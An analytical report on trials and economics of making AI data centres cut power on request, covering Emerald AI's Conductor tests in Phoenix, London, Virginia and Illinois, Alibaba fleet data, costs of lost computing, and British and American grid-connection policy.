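PowerSlider slows decode before prefill and gives some users a cheaper service with looser time limits. On a heavily loaded cluster running reasoning models, it kept 78.3% of goodput under a 30% reduction in the power cap, compared with 47.6% for the best of five existing methods. With models that don't write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, PowerSlider lost no goodput until the reduction exceeded 60%.

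## What the trials in Phoenix, Virginia and Illinois add

The London trial had no live users, and its organisers published only one figure for lost work. Emerald AI's American trials partly address both limitations. In Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025, every job had a stated limit on how far Conductor could slow it. In a later winter test, queries to a language model moved from Virginia to Illinois while Virginia's grid was under strain.

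### Four tiers of tolerance in Phoenix

The Phoenix cluster had 256 NVIDIA A100 GPUs, two generations older than London's chips, in 32 servers at an Oracle cloud data centre. Two local utilities, Arizona Public Service and Salt River Project, set the terms for tests on 1 May and 3 May respectively. Each wanted the cluster to use 25% less power than its average for three hours around the day's peak, with 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp back up. Colangelo and colleagues report in their 2025 preprint that the cluster met these terms both times. *Nature Energy* published a peer-reviewed version in 2026. NVIDIA writes that the cluster cut its power "immediately" on 3 May, but the preprint reports a 15-minute ramp.

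The team put each job into one of four flexibility tiers. Flex 0 jobs had to keep their full speed. Average throughput over three to six hours could fall by up to 10% in Flex 1, 25% in Flex 2 and 50% in Flex 3.

How far a job can slow down during an event depends as much on the averaging period as on the percentage. With a six-hour averaging period, a Flex 3 job can stop completely for a three-hour event and still do half its normal work. A Flex 2 job can run at half speed during the event, and a Flex 1 job at 80%. If the averaging period were only as long as the event, a Flex 3 job could lose no more than 50% of its speed, a Flex 2 job 25%, and a Flex 1 job 10%.

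Emerald AI and the software company Databricks designed four mixes of jobs that combined pretraining of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters with fine-tuning and inference on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The last column of the table weights each job's limit by the number of servers it used.

| Mix (training / inference) | Flex 0 servers | Flex 1 servers | Flex 2 servers | Flex 3 servers | Average slowdown allowed |
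|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (80% / 20%) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 20 | 36% |
| 2 (50% / 50%) | 14 | 0 | 4 | 14 | 25% |
| 3 (50% / 50%) | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 35% |
| 4 (90% / 10%) | 4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 38% |

Mixes 2 and 3 differ mainly in how the team labelled the inference jobs. Mix 2 treats them as live services that must run at full speed, while mix 3 treats them as batch work, and the slowdown allowed across the cluster rises from 25% to 35%. A cloud company's flexibility therefore depends heavily on how its customers label their jobs. In Phoenix, the team chose the labels after consulting industry partners, so no paying customer had accepted them.

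The job mixes gave Conductor plenty of room to cut power. In mixes 1 and 2, training the 13-billion-parameter model used eight of the 32 servers. Pausing that job for three hours would have cut the cluster's GPU power by nearly a quarter, not counting the power idle GPUs still draw. It would also have reduced the job's work over six hours by about half, the maximum allowed for that job.

Colangelo and colleagues compared Conductor's greedy and fair rules for cutting power in 33 experiments of three to six hours, with 212 jobs in total. Power caps under the fair rule ranked first, and they attribute this to the small steps in which software can adjust a cap. Among the methods without caps, pausing and resizing jobs under the fair rule kept the most throughput. The text ranks these policies but gives no throughput figure for any of them, so an operator can't tell how much better the best one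 was.

In the two utility events, Conductor combined power caps with pauses on 3 May but used only pauses and resizing on 1 May. A 25% cut is therefore possible without power caps, at least when the cluster has 15 minutes to reach it.

The team also measured how power caps affected each type of job. Pretraining lost more speed than fine-tuning or inference at medium caps, and most pretraining did so again in the later H200 runs. The number of GPUs in a job made little difference.

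### Phoenix beside London

London was the harder test of control, while Phoenix produced clearer information about the jobs.

| | Phoenix, May 2025 | London, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 256 A100s | 96 Blackwell Ultras |
| Power that the cut applied to | GPUs only | Whole racks |
| Jobs | Fixed set running throughout each experiment | Random jobs, some starting and finishing several times an hour |
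| How Conductor learned their power use | Measured each job beforehand | Learned while the jobs ran |
| Requests | Two forecast peaks and a replayed emergency | 22 events, some without notice |
| Deepest cut | 25% | 40% |
| Time to reach the target | 15 minutes at the two peaks | 30–70 seconds for the fast cuts |
| Longest cut | 3 hours at the two peaks | Over 10 hours |
| Published slowdown | A limit for every job, with no violations | 98.8% of normal throughput for the highest-priority jobs in one test |

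The percentages are not directly comparable because the Phoenix power readings came from nvidia-smi, which measures only the GPUs. If GPUs used 100 kW of every 130 kW, as in the hypothetical London cluster, a 25% cut in their power would lower the whole cluster's power by about 19%. Under the same assumption, London's deepest cut was 52% of GPU power, more than twice the cut in Phoenix.

Each Phoenix experiment also had a fixed set of six or eight jobs, and Conductor had information on how each would respond. Even so, Conductor's 4.52% prediction error was roughly a sixth of the 25% cut. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius don't report a prediction error for London, where prediction should have been harder.

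One Phoenix experiment replayed an emergency from August 2020, when California's grid operator called on reserves after a power station failed during extreme heat. Conductor cut power by 15% and then by a further 10%. The published chart averages power over five-minute windows, which are too long to show whether the cluster could have cut power as quickly as the one in London.

No job in the Phoenix trial lost more throughput than its tier allowed, which gives an upper limit on lost work for every job, whereas London's 98.8% figure covers only the best-protected jobs. For mix 2, the cluster as a whole lost at most 25% of its throughput over the measurement period, with each job weighted by the number of servers it used. The true loss was probably much smaller. If throughput had fallen in proportion to power, cutting power by 25% for three hours would have reduced the work done in a six-hour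 experiment by about 12.5%.

In a later summary, EPRI reported that emissions fell by more than 10% during the London carbon-signal test, a result missing from the partners' report. The summary doesn't include the baseline or how much computing the cluster did during the test. Doing less work would also have lowered emissions, so the figure doesn't show how much of the reduction came from moving work to cleaner hours.

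The 33 successful experiments in Phoenix also add to the evidence on reliability. They rule out a failure rate above about 9%, by the same calculation used earlier for London's 22 events. This assumes the experiments were independent, although they used only four mixes of jobs on the same cluster.

How often data centres must cut power also matters. Colangelo and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States could connect up to 100 GW of new data centres if they cut power by about 25% for up to 200 hours a year. They describe this as "far less than 1% of the time", but 200 hours is 2.3% of a year, or about 67 three-hour events. If many of these events fell in one hot summer, the overhead of checkpoints might no longer be negligible.

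### Moving queries from Virginia to Illinois

In Phoenix, Conductor left live inference alone and reduced the power used by other jobs. That approach fails at a site that mostly runs live inference, and Colangelo and colleagues named moving work between regions as the next step. Williams and colleagues tested this with two identical Oracle clusters, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and one in Chicago. Each had 80 NVIDIA H100 GPUs and a nominal power of 60 kW.

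Every active GPU ran its own copy of the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. A load balancer distributed incoming requests between the cities based on how long requests were taking. During a winter peak on the network of Dominion Energy, Ashburn's utility, the team capped every Ashburn GPU at 375 W, a little over half the chip's 700 W maximum. The cluster ramped down over 15 minutes and held the new limit for three hours. The team's method also included taking GPUs out of service.

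As replies from Ashburn slowed, the load balancer sent more requests to Chicago. It needed no information about the grid, because the delay was enough to redirect the traffic. About 10% of Ashburn's traffic moved, and Chicago's power rose by 3.1 kW, or about 5% of its nominal 60 kW.

In Ashburn, the average wait for the first token of a reply rose by about 30 milliseconds and stayed at that level during the event. In Chicago, the wait jumped briefly when the extra requests arrived, then fell after the software brought more GPUs into service.

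A person using a chatbot would hardly notice 30 milliseconds, but it would be too long for the model-generated virtual world that Sivaram described, with 25 milliseconds per frame. Requests that move also travel farther. Ashburn and Chicago are about 900 km apart, so light in an optical fibre needs at least 9 milliseconds for the round trip. The team also monitored the total time per request, but the paper's text gives no figure for it.

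The traffic came from AIPerf, NVIDIA's benchmarking tool, although Williams and colleagues call it "live" in their introduction. The team kept the load constant, whereas real users send requests in bursts.

Moving a query from Ashburn to Chicago also moves the demand for the electricity needed to answer it, so the local wires and substations in Ashburn carry less and those in Chicago carry more. This helps when Virginia is short of capacity and Illinois has some to spare. If a cold spell strains both networks, the transfer relieves one by adding to the strain on the other. PJM, which runs the high-voltage grid across much of the eastern United States, covers both places, so the transfer can relieve a bottleneck in Virginia but does little for a shortage of generation across PJM as a whole.

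The text doesn't state how far Ashburn's power fell, so the effect on total electricity use is unknown. The cap limited its 80 GPUs to a total of 30 kW, but about 90% of the traffic stayed there. Either the GPUs already had spare capacity, or the cap slowed them much less than it cut their power. The second explanation would fit the measurements of memory-bound inference in the previous section.

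The receiving site needs spare capacity too. Chicago could bring extra GPUs into service, but a cluster as busy as London's would have had no spare GPUs. If Chicago's power kept rising at the same rate, taking all of Ashburn's traffic would add about 31 kW. An operator could pause flexible jobs at the receiving site to make room, or keep expensive GPUs idle in case of an event.

The same limits would apply in Britain. Sending a London data centre's queries to Scotland could relieve a bottleneck around London on a January evening. It would not have helped after the power station failures of August 2019, when the whole of Great Britain was short of generation. To help then, the queries would have had to leave the British grid within about a minute, whereas the American test allowed 15 minutes.

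### Portland, Santa Clara and Aurora

Emerald AI announced results from Hillsboro, near Portland, Oregon, in March 2026. The local utility, Portland General Electric, sent the requests to a cluster of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell Ultra systems. Conductor cut power by 20% during a simulated spell of freezing rain. During a replay of the June 2021 heatwave, it cut power by at least 25% for six hours or more on three days in a row.

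Another Hillsboro test lasted 24 hours, more than twice as long as London's longest, though the press release doesn't give the size of the cut. Conductor also responded to electricity prices from the Californian market. These tests provide better evidence than London's on repeated and very long events. But Emerald AI gives neither the size of the cluster nor any measure of lost work, even though it calls this its largest and most advanced joint demonstration with NVIDIA.

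Emerald AI counts five demonstrations up to that point, and NVIDIA lists them by location as Phoenix, Chicago, Virginia, Portland and London. Chicago and Virginia were the two sites in one inference test, so the published descriptions cover four separate trials.

The pilot in Santa Clara, California, involves an NVIDIA data centre and Silicon Valley Power, the city-owned utility. Schuk reports in *At SVP, AI Drives Electricity Demand — and Soon Will Also Manage It* that data centres use 60% of the utility's electricity. That makes flexibility more valuable to it than to a utility with few such customers. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

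Aurora, in Manassas, Virginia, would be the first test at the scale of a commercial site. Its planned capacity is 96 MW, about 740 times the power of the London cluster. S&P Global (2025) reported that NVIDIA, Emerald AI, EPRI, PJM and the data centre company Digital Realty presented the project in October 2025 and expected it to open in the first half of 2026. The opening has since slipped to late 2026, according to Construction Dive, and EPRI planned its flexibility tests for the same period. There was no public sign of an opening by early December.

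Aurora should provide evidence about large-scale operation that small clusters cannot. The London partners expect cooling to be the main added difficulty, because software will have to coordinate power and airflow across thousands of GPUs. EPRI's DCFlex programme also announced six further demonstrations in the United States and Europe in February 2026.

### Tests without Emerald AI

All of these trials used Emerald AI's software and NVIDIA chips, and 10 of the Phoenix preprint's 15 authors work for Emerald AI. An independent trial would be valuable, but the closest examples test something different.

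The data centre developer Verrus and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, a US government research institute, used a 70 MW data centre testbed to demonstrate rapid cuts in grid power and "islanding", in which a site disconnects from the grid and runs on its own supply. *Power Access for AI*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the flexible equipment as "non-GPU IT infrastructure". The test is much larger than the one in London, but it provides no evidence about slowing AI jobs.

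Google has used demand response at its data centres since at least 2023, according to a company post that Colangelo and colleagues cite. Williams and colleagues write that most earlier work in the field used ordinary processors or covered only limited cuts at peak times.

A second project in Hillsboro does not use Conductor. Portland General Electric used software from the start-up Gridcare to find spare capacity on its network for data centres willing to be flexible. Aligned Data Centers is building a 31 MW battery across the street from its Hillsboro site, and the utility expects the wider project to let it connect about 80 MW of new data centre load, St. John reports in *Oregon utility tries out a faster, cheaper way to power data centers*. While such a battery is discharging, a data centre can take less power from the grid and keep its GPUs at full speed.

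## What production records and cost estimates say about larger sites

National Grid expects Britain to have more than 6 GW of data centres by 2030 and estimates that AI sites could return more than 2 GW, about a third of that total, to the grid when needed. The press release doesn't explain how National Grid reached the 2 GW estimate, and the full report by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius doesn't include it. A third lies between the 30% and 40% cuts in London, so National Grid may have applied the trial's result to the whole country.

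The 6 GW appears to include all data centres, while the 2 GW would come only from those that run AI. If AI sites made up half of the total, they would have to cut their power by two thirds. The total may turn out larger than 6 GW. Campbell reports that Ofgem counts 8.2 GW of capacity due to connect by 2030, and 2 GW is only 24% of that.

### What Alibaba's records show

The London trial can't show what share of a national fleet could adjust its power use, because the organisers chose the jobs. Records from a working fleet are better evidence. Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, analysed 185 days of records from 155,410 GPUs that the Chinese company Alibaba runs in 17 clusters. Work that Alibaba could have stopped immediately accounted for an average of 12.1% of the GPU power that jobs used, but only 6.35% of the whole site's power, which includes cooling and other equipment.

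Alibaba published no power readings, so Li estimated power from hourly records of how many GPUs each job held and how busy they were. The calculation resembles the simple utilisation formula described earlier, but it replaces the straight line with separate curves for training, live inference, batch inference and other work. Live inference needs its own curve because it can draw a lot of power while the chip's processors look almost idle. Li then added the power of ordinary processors and unused GPUs, and a further 20% for cooling and electrical losses. To test the assumptions, Li ran the model 300 times with different values. The central estimate of the fleet's average power was 55.8 MW, within a range of about 46 to 69 MW.

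Alibaba's scheduler can already stop low-priority jobs at short notice, so Li counted all of them as available. These jobs used 6.0 MW on average, but 2.4 MW of that was idle power, which a GPU keeps drawing after its job stops unless the operator also switches off the server. Stopping the jobs and leaving the servers on would have saved about 3.55 MW.

A planner also needs to know how much of that saving will be available when a request arrives. For a four-hour event, Li took every possible starting hour in the records and found the lowest stoppable power over the next four hours. It was at least 2.32 MW in 95% of cases. The last column of the table applies Alibaba's percentages to 6 GW of British data centres.

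| Measure of stoppable power | Alibaba's fleet | Share of the whole site's power | Same share of 6 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.55 MW | 6.4% | 380 MW |
| Dependable for 1 hour | 2.51 MW | 4.5% | 270 MW |
| Dependable for 4 hours | 2.32 MW | 4.2% | 250 MW |
| Dependable for 24 hours | 1.95 MW | 3.5% | 210 MW |

The dependable saving falls with duration because a longer event is more likely to include an hour with little low-priority work. Combining clusters helps, since one may have plenty of such work when another has none. For a single cluster, the dependable four-hour saving was 38% of its average saving. For 13 clusters together it was 66%, and it would have been 73% if they had varied independently. Li could trace only about a third of the correlation between clusters to the time of day, the day of the week and changes in capacity. A national estimate that adds up many sites could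 have the same weakness, because their flexible work may run short at the same time.

Li found that postponing high-priority jobs as they arrived would have gained almost nothing. Training and batch jobs that had waited in the queue for at least an hour would have provided an average of 0.008 MW, none of it dependable. This result has little bearing on London, where Conductor deliberately delayed jobs, because it reflects how long Alibaba's scheduler made jobs wait. The jobs' owners might have accepted much longer delays.

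The study has other limits. Nobody has checked the modelled power against Alibaba's meters, though changing the assumptions moved the 12.1% figure only between about 10% and 13%. Hourly records can't be used to measure response within a minute. They also have no calendar dates, so Li could not check whether low-priority work was scarce during cold weather or other periods of grid stress. Another operator may have a very different mix of jobs, and even Alibaba's fleet grew by 39% in six months.

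Li also assumed that every low-priority job would stop cleanly and that the scheduler would leave the freed GPUs empty, so the result is an upper limit on what stopping these jobs can achieve. If a control system could deliver only half of the possible saving, the dependable four-hour figure would fall to 1.16 MW.

### Adding power caps

Emerald AI could reply that Li counted only the jobs Alibaba could stop, whereas Conductor also slows jobs that keep running. That is a substantial omission. In *Multiscale Grid Intelligence to Fight AI Data Centre Grid Defection*, Morstyn, Zhou and Whitfield cite tests in which capping an NVIDIA A40 at 70% of its rated power slowed programs by only 3–15%. They say manufacturers usually allow caps as low as about 50%.

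Li's figures allow a rough estimate of how much caps would add to the savings. High-priority training and batch inference used about 9.7 MW. Halving that with caps would save 4.9 MW, bringing the total with the stopped jobs to 8.4 MW, or 15% of the site's power. This is more than twice Li's figure but less than half of the one-third reduction that National Grid's estimate requires. To reach a third, Alibaba would have to cut the remaining work, which includes live inference, by about 75%, unless the ordinary processors and cooling also used less power.

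A site full of Blackwell chips should save a somewhat larger share of its power than Alibaba's site, where jobs on the GPUs used only 53% of the power. In the hypothetical London cluster, GPUs use 77% of rack power, or 64% of site power if cooling and losses add 20%. The same stops and caps would then cut site power by about 18%.

Emerald AI could also argue that the supply of flexible work depends on what operators offer for it. Alibaba's users received no grid payment for marking a job as low priority. With a large enough discount, more customers would presumably accept interruptions, and a site that specialised in fine-tuning might reach 30% or more. For the 2 GW estimate to hold, most AI sites in Britain would need such customers, on winter evenings as well as at night.

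### From 130 kW to 100 MW

Aurora has not yet opened, but some of the difficulties of running Conductor at commercial scale are already clear.

The London targets covered the racks but not the building's cooling. A grid operator would normally measure a commercial site's power where it connects to the network, which includes cooling and electrical losses. Li assumes these add 20% to the computing equipment's power, so a 100 MW site would have about 83 MW of computing equipment. The GPUs would draw 64 MW if their share of that power were the same as in the invented cluster. If cooling falls in step with the heat, a 30% cut in site power requires the GPUs to use 39% less, the same as in London. If cooling stays constant, they have to use 47% less. The 47% figure is more realistic for a cut within a minute, because the coolant and equipment stay warm after the GPUs slow down.

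With some notice, a site can make part of the power cut through its cooling system. Ji, Crozier and Liska (2026), in *Quantifying and Attributing Power Flexibility from GPU-Heavy Data Centers*, simulated a site with 100 servers that chills its coolant in advance and lets it warm up during an hour when electricity is expensive. This reduced the site's power by 8 kW, or about 4%, without slowing any jobs.

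Large jobs can also make a site's power harder to hold steady. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single server's power can change by thousands of watts within milliseconds during training, and that all the servers in a job change together. The paper estimates that a 100 MW site would hold about 9,500 servers with eight GPUs each. If one job used all of them and each server's power swung by 2 kW, the site's power would swing by 19 MW, nearly two thirds of the 30 MW in a 30% cut. London's jobs were small and unrelated, so their swings mostly cancelled out. A large site might need batteries or other equipment to smooth its power before it could follow a target second by second.

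Contracts are also more complicated at larger sites. Nebius owns the London cluster and runs the software on it, so it can decide which jobs to slow. Many large data centres are colocation sites, where a landlord supplies the building and power and tenants bring their own GPUs. The landlord signs the grid contract but usually can't cap a tenant's chips. Each tenant would have to agree in advance to reduce its power on request, and someone would have to pay if a tenant failed to.

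The catch-up after an event also matters more at this scale. If Alibaba's fleet cut 2.32 MW for four hours, it would postpone 9.3 MWh of electricity use. Li estimates it would later need 10.4 MWh to finish the work, because jobs that save a checkpoint every hour lose half an hour of progress on average when they stop. Li assumes the fleet could raise its power by 10% of what its other jobs normally use. Catching up would then take about four and a half hours at about 2.3 MW above normal.

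If British data centres followed the same pattern, a 2 GW cut from four to eight o'clock on a winter evening would be followed by an extra 2 GW of demand until half past midnight. That is manageable because other demand falls late in the evening, but the system operator would have to plan for it. The surge would be smaller if many of the sites were already full.

### What the lost work is worth

The H100 clusters in Virginia and Illinois had a nominal power of about 0.75 kW per GPU. If pausing jobs saved all of that power, an operator would have to idle 1,333 GPUs for an hour to save 1 MWh. Ji and colleagues assume that commercial computing sells for $2.30 per GPU-hour, which they call relatively high. At that price, the operator would lose about $3,070 in sales. Rental prices change often, and each 10-cent change raises or lowers the loss by about $133.

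The loss is larger if the GPUs keep drawing idle power. In Ji and colleagues' simulation, an idle server draws 30% of its maximum power. Power caps lose less work than pauses, and dividing by the Power Flexibility Index gives a rough estimate of how much less.

| How the operator saves 1 MWh | GPU-hours lost | Lost revenue at $2.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses jobs, GPUs draw no power | 1,333 | $3,070 |
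| Pauses jobs, idle power of 30% | 1,905 | $4,380 |
| Caps dense models (index of 1.27) | 1,050 | $2,410 |
| Caps mixture-of-experts fine-tuning (index of 2.10) | 635 | $1,460 |

An estimate based on equipment costs gives a similar order of magnitude. Kingsley (2026), in *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads*, modelled an inference site with 720 processors and 1 MW of computing equipment. Repaying the investment accounts for 87.3% of the site's total cost, and electricity for only 3.7%. The investment costs about $1,900 an hour whether or not the site is running, while an hour's electricity costs about $80. Switching the site off therefore saves about 4% of what the idle equipment costs. Kingsley assumed many of the inputs, including the price of the racks, which accounts for most of the cost.

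Lost revenue can be much lower than the cost of the equipment. At the price per token in Kingsley's main case, the site's revenue is only about $610 per MWh, which doesn't cover its costs. An operator in that position might accept a modest payment to stop work for an hour, even though it would still be losing money on the chips.

These figures treat the work as lost, but an operator with idle GPUs can do it later. Ji and colleagues simulated 400 GPUs and 150 jobs over five days, with a one-hour price rise that the scheduler knew about beforehand. When electricity cost $30–300 per MWh in that hour, the scheduler saved about 12 kW, or 6% of the site's power, by shifting cooling and moving small jobs that had been filling gaps between larger ones. At $600, it began to reorder or delay other jobs slightly. Substantial delays became worthwhile only above $3,000, close to the estimated cost of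 pausing H100s.

Compared with a standard first-come, first-served scheduler, saving power reduced the site's revenue by only 0.1% but raised the average waiting time from 1.4 to 3.2 hours. The savings also shrank as the site got busier. When the simulated scheduler was given all the jobs in advance, it reduced power by 19.6% with 100 jobs in the queue and by 4.9% with 200. Good commercial operators try to keep their sites busy. Kingsley, for example, recommends that tenants pool their demand so that fewer processors sit idle. That would make better use of the investment but leave less room to cut power at low cost.

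Ji and colleagues describe prices up to about $300 per MWh as comparable to what generators charge. A British flexibility service paying that much could attract the small savings from cooling and scheduling gaps, but it wouldn't compensate an operator for pausing full GPUs. Morstyn and colleagues similarly expect slowing AI jobs to be profitable only for very fast services or during extreme grid stress. In earlier work based on cloud computing prices, they found that AI data centres could compete on cost in the British, German and Australian electricity markets.

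### Why an earlier connection may be worth far more

The payment per MWh may hardly matter to a developer without a grid connection. Suppose a 100 MW site agrees to cut its power by 25% for 200 hours a year, the terms in the American estimate that Colangelo and colleagues cited for Phoenix. If work falls in proportion to power, the site loses the equivalent of 50 hours at full output, or 0.6% of the year. At $3,070 per MWh, that costs about $15 million. Opening a year earlier would add 8,760 hours, as much work as the site would lose in 175 years of such cuts. This ratio is the same at any price per GPU-hour, since the price applies equally to the work gained and the work lost.

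The comparison overstates the benefit of connecting early, because a developer still waiting for a connection hasn't yet paid for the GPUs or the electricity, so it loses only profit. If profit were 10% of revenue, connecting a year early would make up for 17.5 years of cuts, which is still longer than the chips would last. The deal would be worse if the cuts were deeper or more frequent than promised, or if customers left because of them.

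Newkirk and colleagues found that how soon a site gets power can matter more than the cost of energy. They compared a grid connection in the United States with private power supplies, and included the value of computing that a site can't do while it waits. Solar panels and batteries on a direct-current network were rarely the cheapest source of energy, but were the cheapest option overall in 85% of locations. The share fell to 55% if gas plants could be ready sooner.

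Morstyn and colleagues cite an average wait of seven to ten years for a grid connection in established data centre regions, including the UK. They calculate that if new data centres cut their peak demand by 30%, Britain could host as much data centre capacity in 2029 as it would otherwise host in 2035. They call this an order-of-magnitude estimate, because they used the planned capacity of new transformers to represent the whole network. Local bottlenecks and a shortage of power stations could prevent much of the gain.

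The result also depends heavily on the 30% power cut. A network with room for 100 MW of fixed demand could host 143 MW of data centres that reliably cut their power by 30%, but only 107 MW if they cut it by Li's 6.35%. The smaller cut would still bring connection dates forward, but by much less than six years.

### What the partners propose

The partners' first proposal is to use non-firm connections more widely. They describe an agreement that lets the grid operator curtail an AI site "during specific constraint windows". The offer's appeal would depend on the number and length of those windows.

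They also want flexibility markets to pay enough to attract large sites. They argue that this income would make computing cheaper for British companies and reduce what consumers pay for networks and power stations. At roughly $3,000 per MWh for paused H100s, a market could buy a few hours of deep cuts in power use a year from busy sites. Frequent cuts would have to come from sites with spare GPUs and work that can wait.

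The last proposal is a transmission tariff that varies with grid conditions, so that a site pays less if it moves training to windy hours. This would reach data centres that already have a connection and so have nothing to gain from the queue. But in Kingsley's model, even free electricity would lower the site's total cost by less than 4%. A cheaper tariff could persuade an operator to move work into hours when it has idle GPUs, but not to pause GPUs that would otherwise be busy.

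British rules have changed only in part, since Ofgem was still consulting in autumn 2026 on its plans for new non-firm connections and for compulsory cuts. Ofgem has also asked for views on updated proposals in its *Connections end-to-end review*. According to Campbell, a parliamentary committee was still examining the government's draft policy statement on data centres on 7 December 2026.

### The AI Energy Management Alliance

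Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA launched the AI Energy Management Alliance on 16 September 2026 to seek similar changes in the United States. Stan (2026) reports in *Google and Nvidia launch alliance for flexible data centres* that National Grid and Anthropic are among its 18 launch partners. Power producers and battery companies have also joined. The group is a relaunch of a largely inactive association from 2014 that represented companies selling demand response.

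According to Parker (2026) in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, the alliance wants faster connections for data centres that make credible and verifiable promises to reduce their power use. It also wants grid companies to agree a site's obligations before it connects, including how it behaves in an emergency and when it must stay connected through a brief disturbance. It wants the industry to use standard technical requirements, performance measures and data. Finally, it wants connection charges to reflect both the costs a site causes and those it helps to avoid, such as the cost of a new substation.

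Under these principles, a site could keep its promise by slowing jobs, discharging batteries or running its own generators. Google says it has already agreed with American utilities to make 1 GW of its demand flexible, according to *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers* (Harder, 2026). Sivaram told Harder that a site should get a faster or larger connection only if its cuts are "verifiable and enforceable". CSIS proposes a similar exchange and adds that planners should count the flexibility in their reliability studies.

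In June 2026, US federal regulators told regional grid operators to examine new ways to connect large, flexible customers. But Trabish (2026) reported in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* that utilities and data centres still had no common operating guidelines that month. Greenbaum (2026) points out in *Nvidia And Google Form AI Energy Management Alliance* that the alliance also has to win over data centre developers.

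### Why operators may refuse to give up control

An operator may refuse to let anyone slow its computing even if it accepts that flexibility helps the grid. It has spent most of its money on GPUs, and its customers pay for the speed of those GPUs. Under a flexible connection, the grid company would decide when to cut power, but the operator would have to answer to its customers and pay any compensation. The operator would also depend on outside software to choose the right jobs to slow within seconds. In London, Conductor slowed a high-priority job, which on a commercial site might have belonged to the operator's largest client.

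Lenders also care more about the worst year than about the average number of hours of cuts. A site that expects 50 hours may face 500 if a transmission line is late or the winter is harsh. Unless the contract caps those hours, the operator can't promise its customers a level of service, and the bank can't calculate how much income is safe. A developer might reasonably prefer to wait for a firm connection or build in another country.

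A data centre can support the grid without slowing any jobs by switching to the backup power it already needs. Morstyn and colleagues note that the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centre reliability, recommends 72 hours of backup for its third tier and 96 for its fourth. UPS batteries take over within milliseconds of a fault, and diesel generators start in 10 to 30 seconds. A site with this equipment could disconnect from the grid for a whole winter evening while every GPU runs at full speed. It would cut its grid demand by 100%, compared with 40% in the London trial, and meet the terms of an ordinary non-firm connection.

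Backup generators burn fuel and pollute the air, and running them for the grid leaves less reserve for a real power failure. Batteries avoid the local pollution but cost more for longer events. Software needs little new equipment and can reduce the size of the batteries or the hours generators run. At a site that does a lot of fine-tuning, it may be the cheapest way to provide the first 10% or 20% of a cut. Operators whose GPUs mostly serve live users have good reason to choose batteries.

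Critics outside the industry object to the pollution and energy use that more data centres would bring. Campbell, advocacy director at Foxglove, argues that building even a fraction of those in the queue would greatly increase pollution and the burden on Britain's energy supplies. Flexible connections are meant to let more data centres onto the grid, and slowing jobs at peak times does little to reduce the electricity they use over a year. Li estimates that stopping and restarting jobs uses extra energy, equal to 12.5% of the energy postponed in a four-hour event. Conductor can reduce the need for new power lines, but addressing the critics' concerns would take cleaner electricity or fewer data centres.

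More precise contracts could address some of the operators' concerns. Li recommends specifying how long a cut lasts, how reliably the site must deliver it, which clusters take part, how long they have to recover and when the parties recalculate the amount. A 100 MW site might promise 5 MW for four hours from its low-priority jobs and another 25 MW from batteries, with a fixed maximum number of events a year. The operator would know in advance how much computing it could lose. The planner would be promised less than a third of the load, but the site would be more likely to deliver it.
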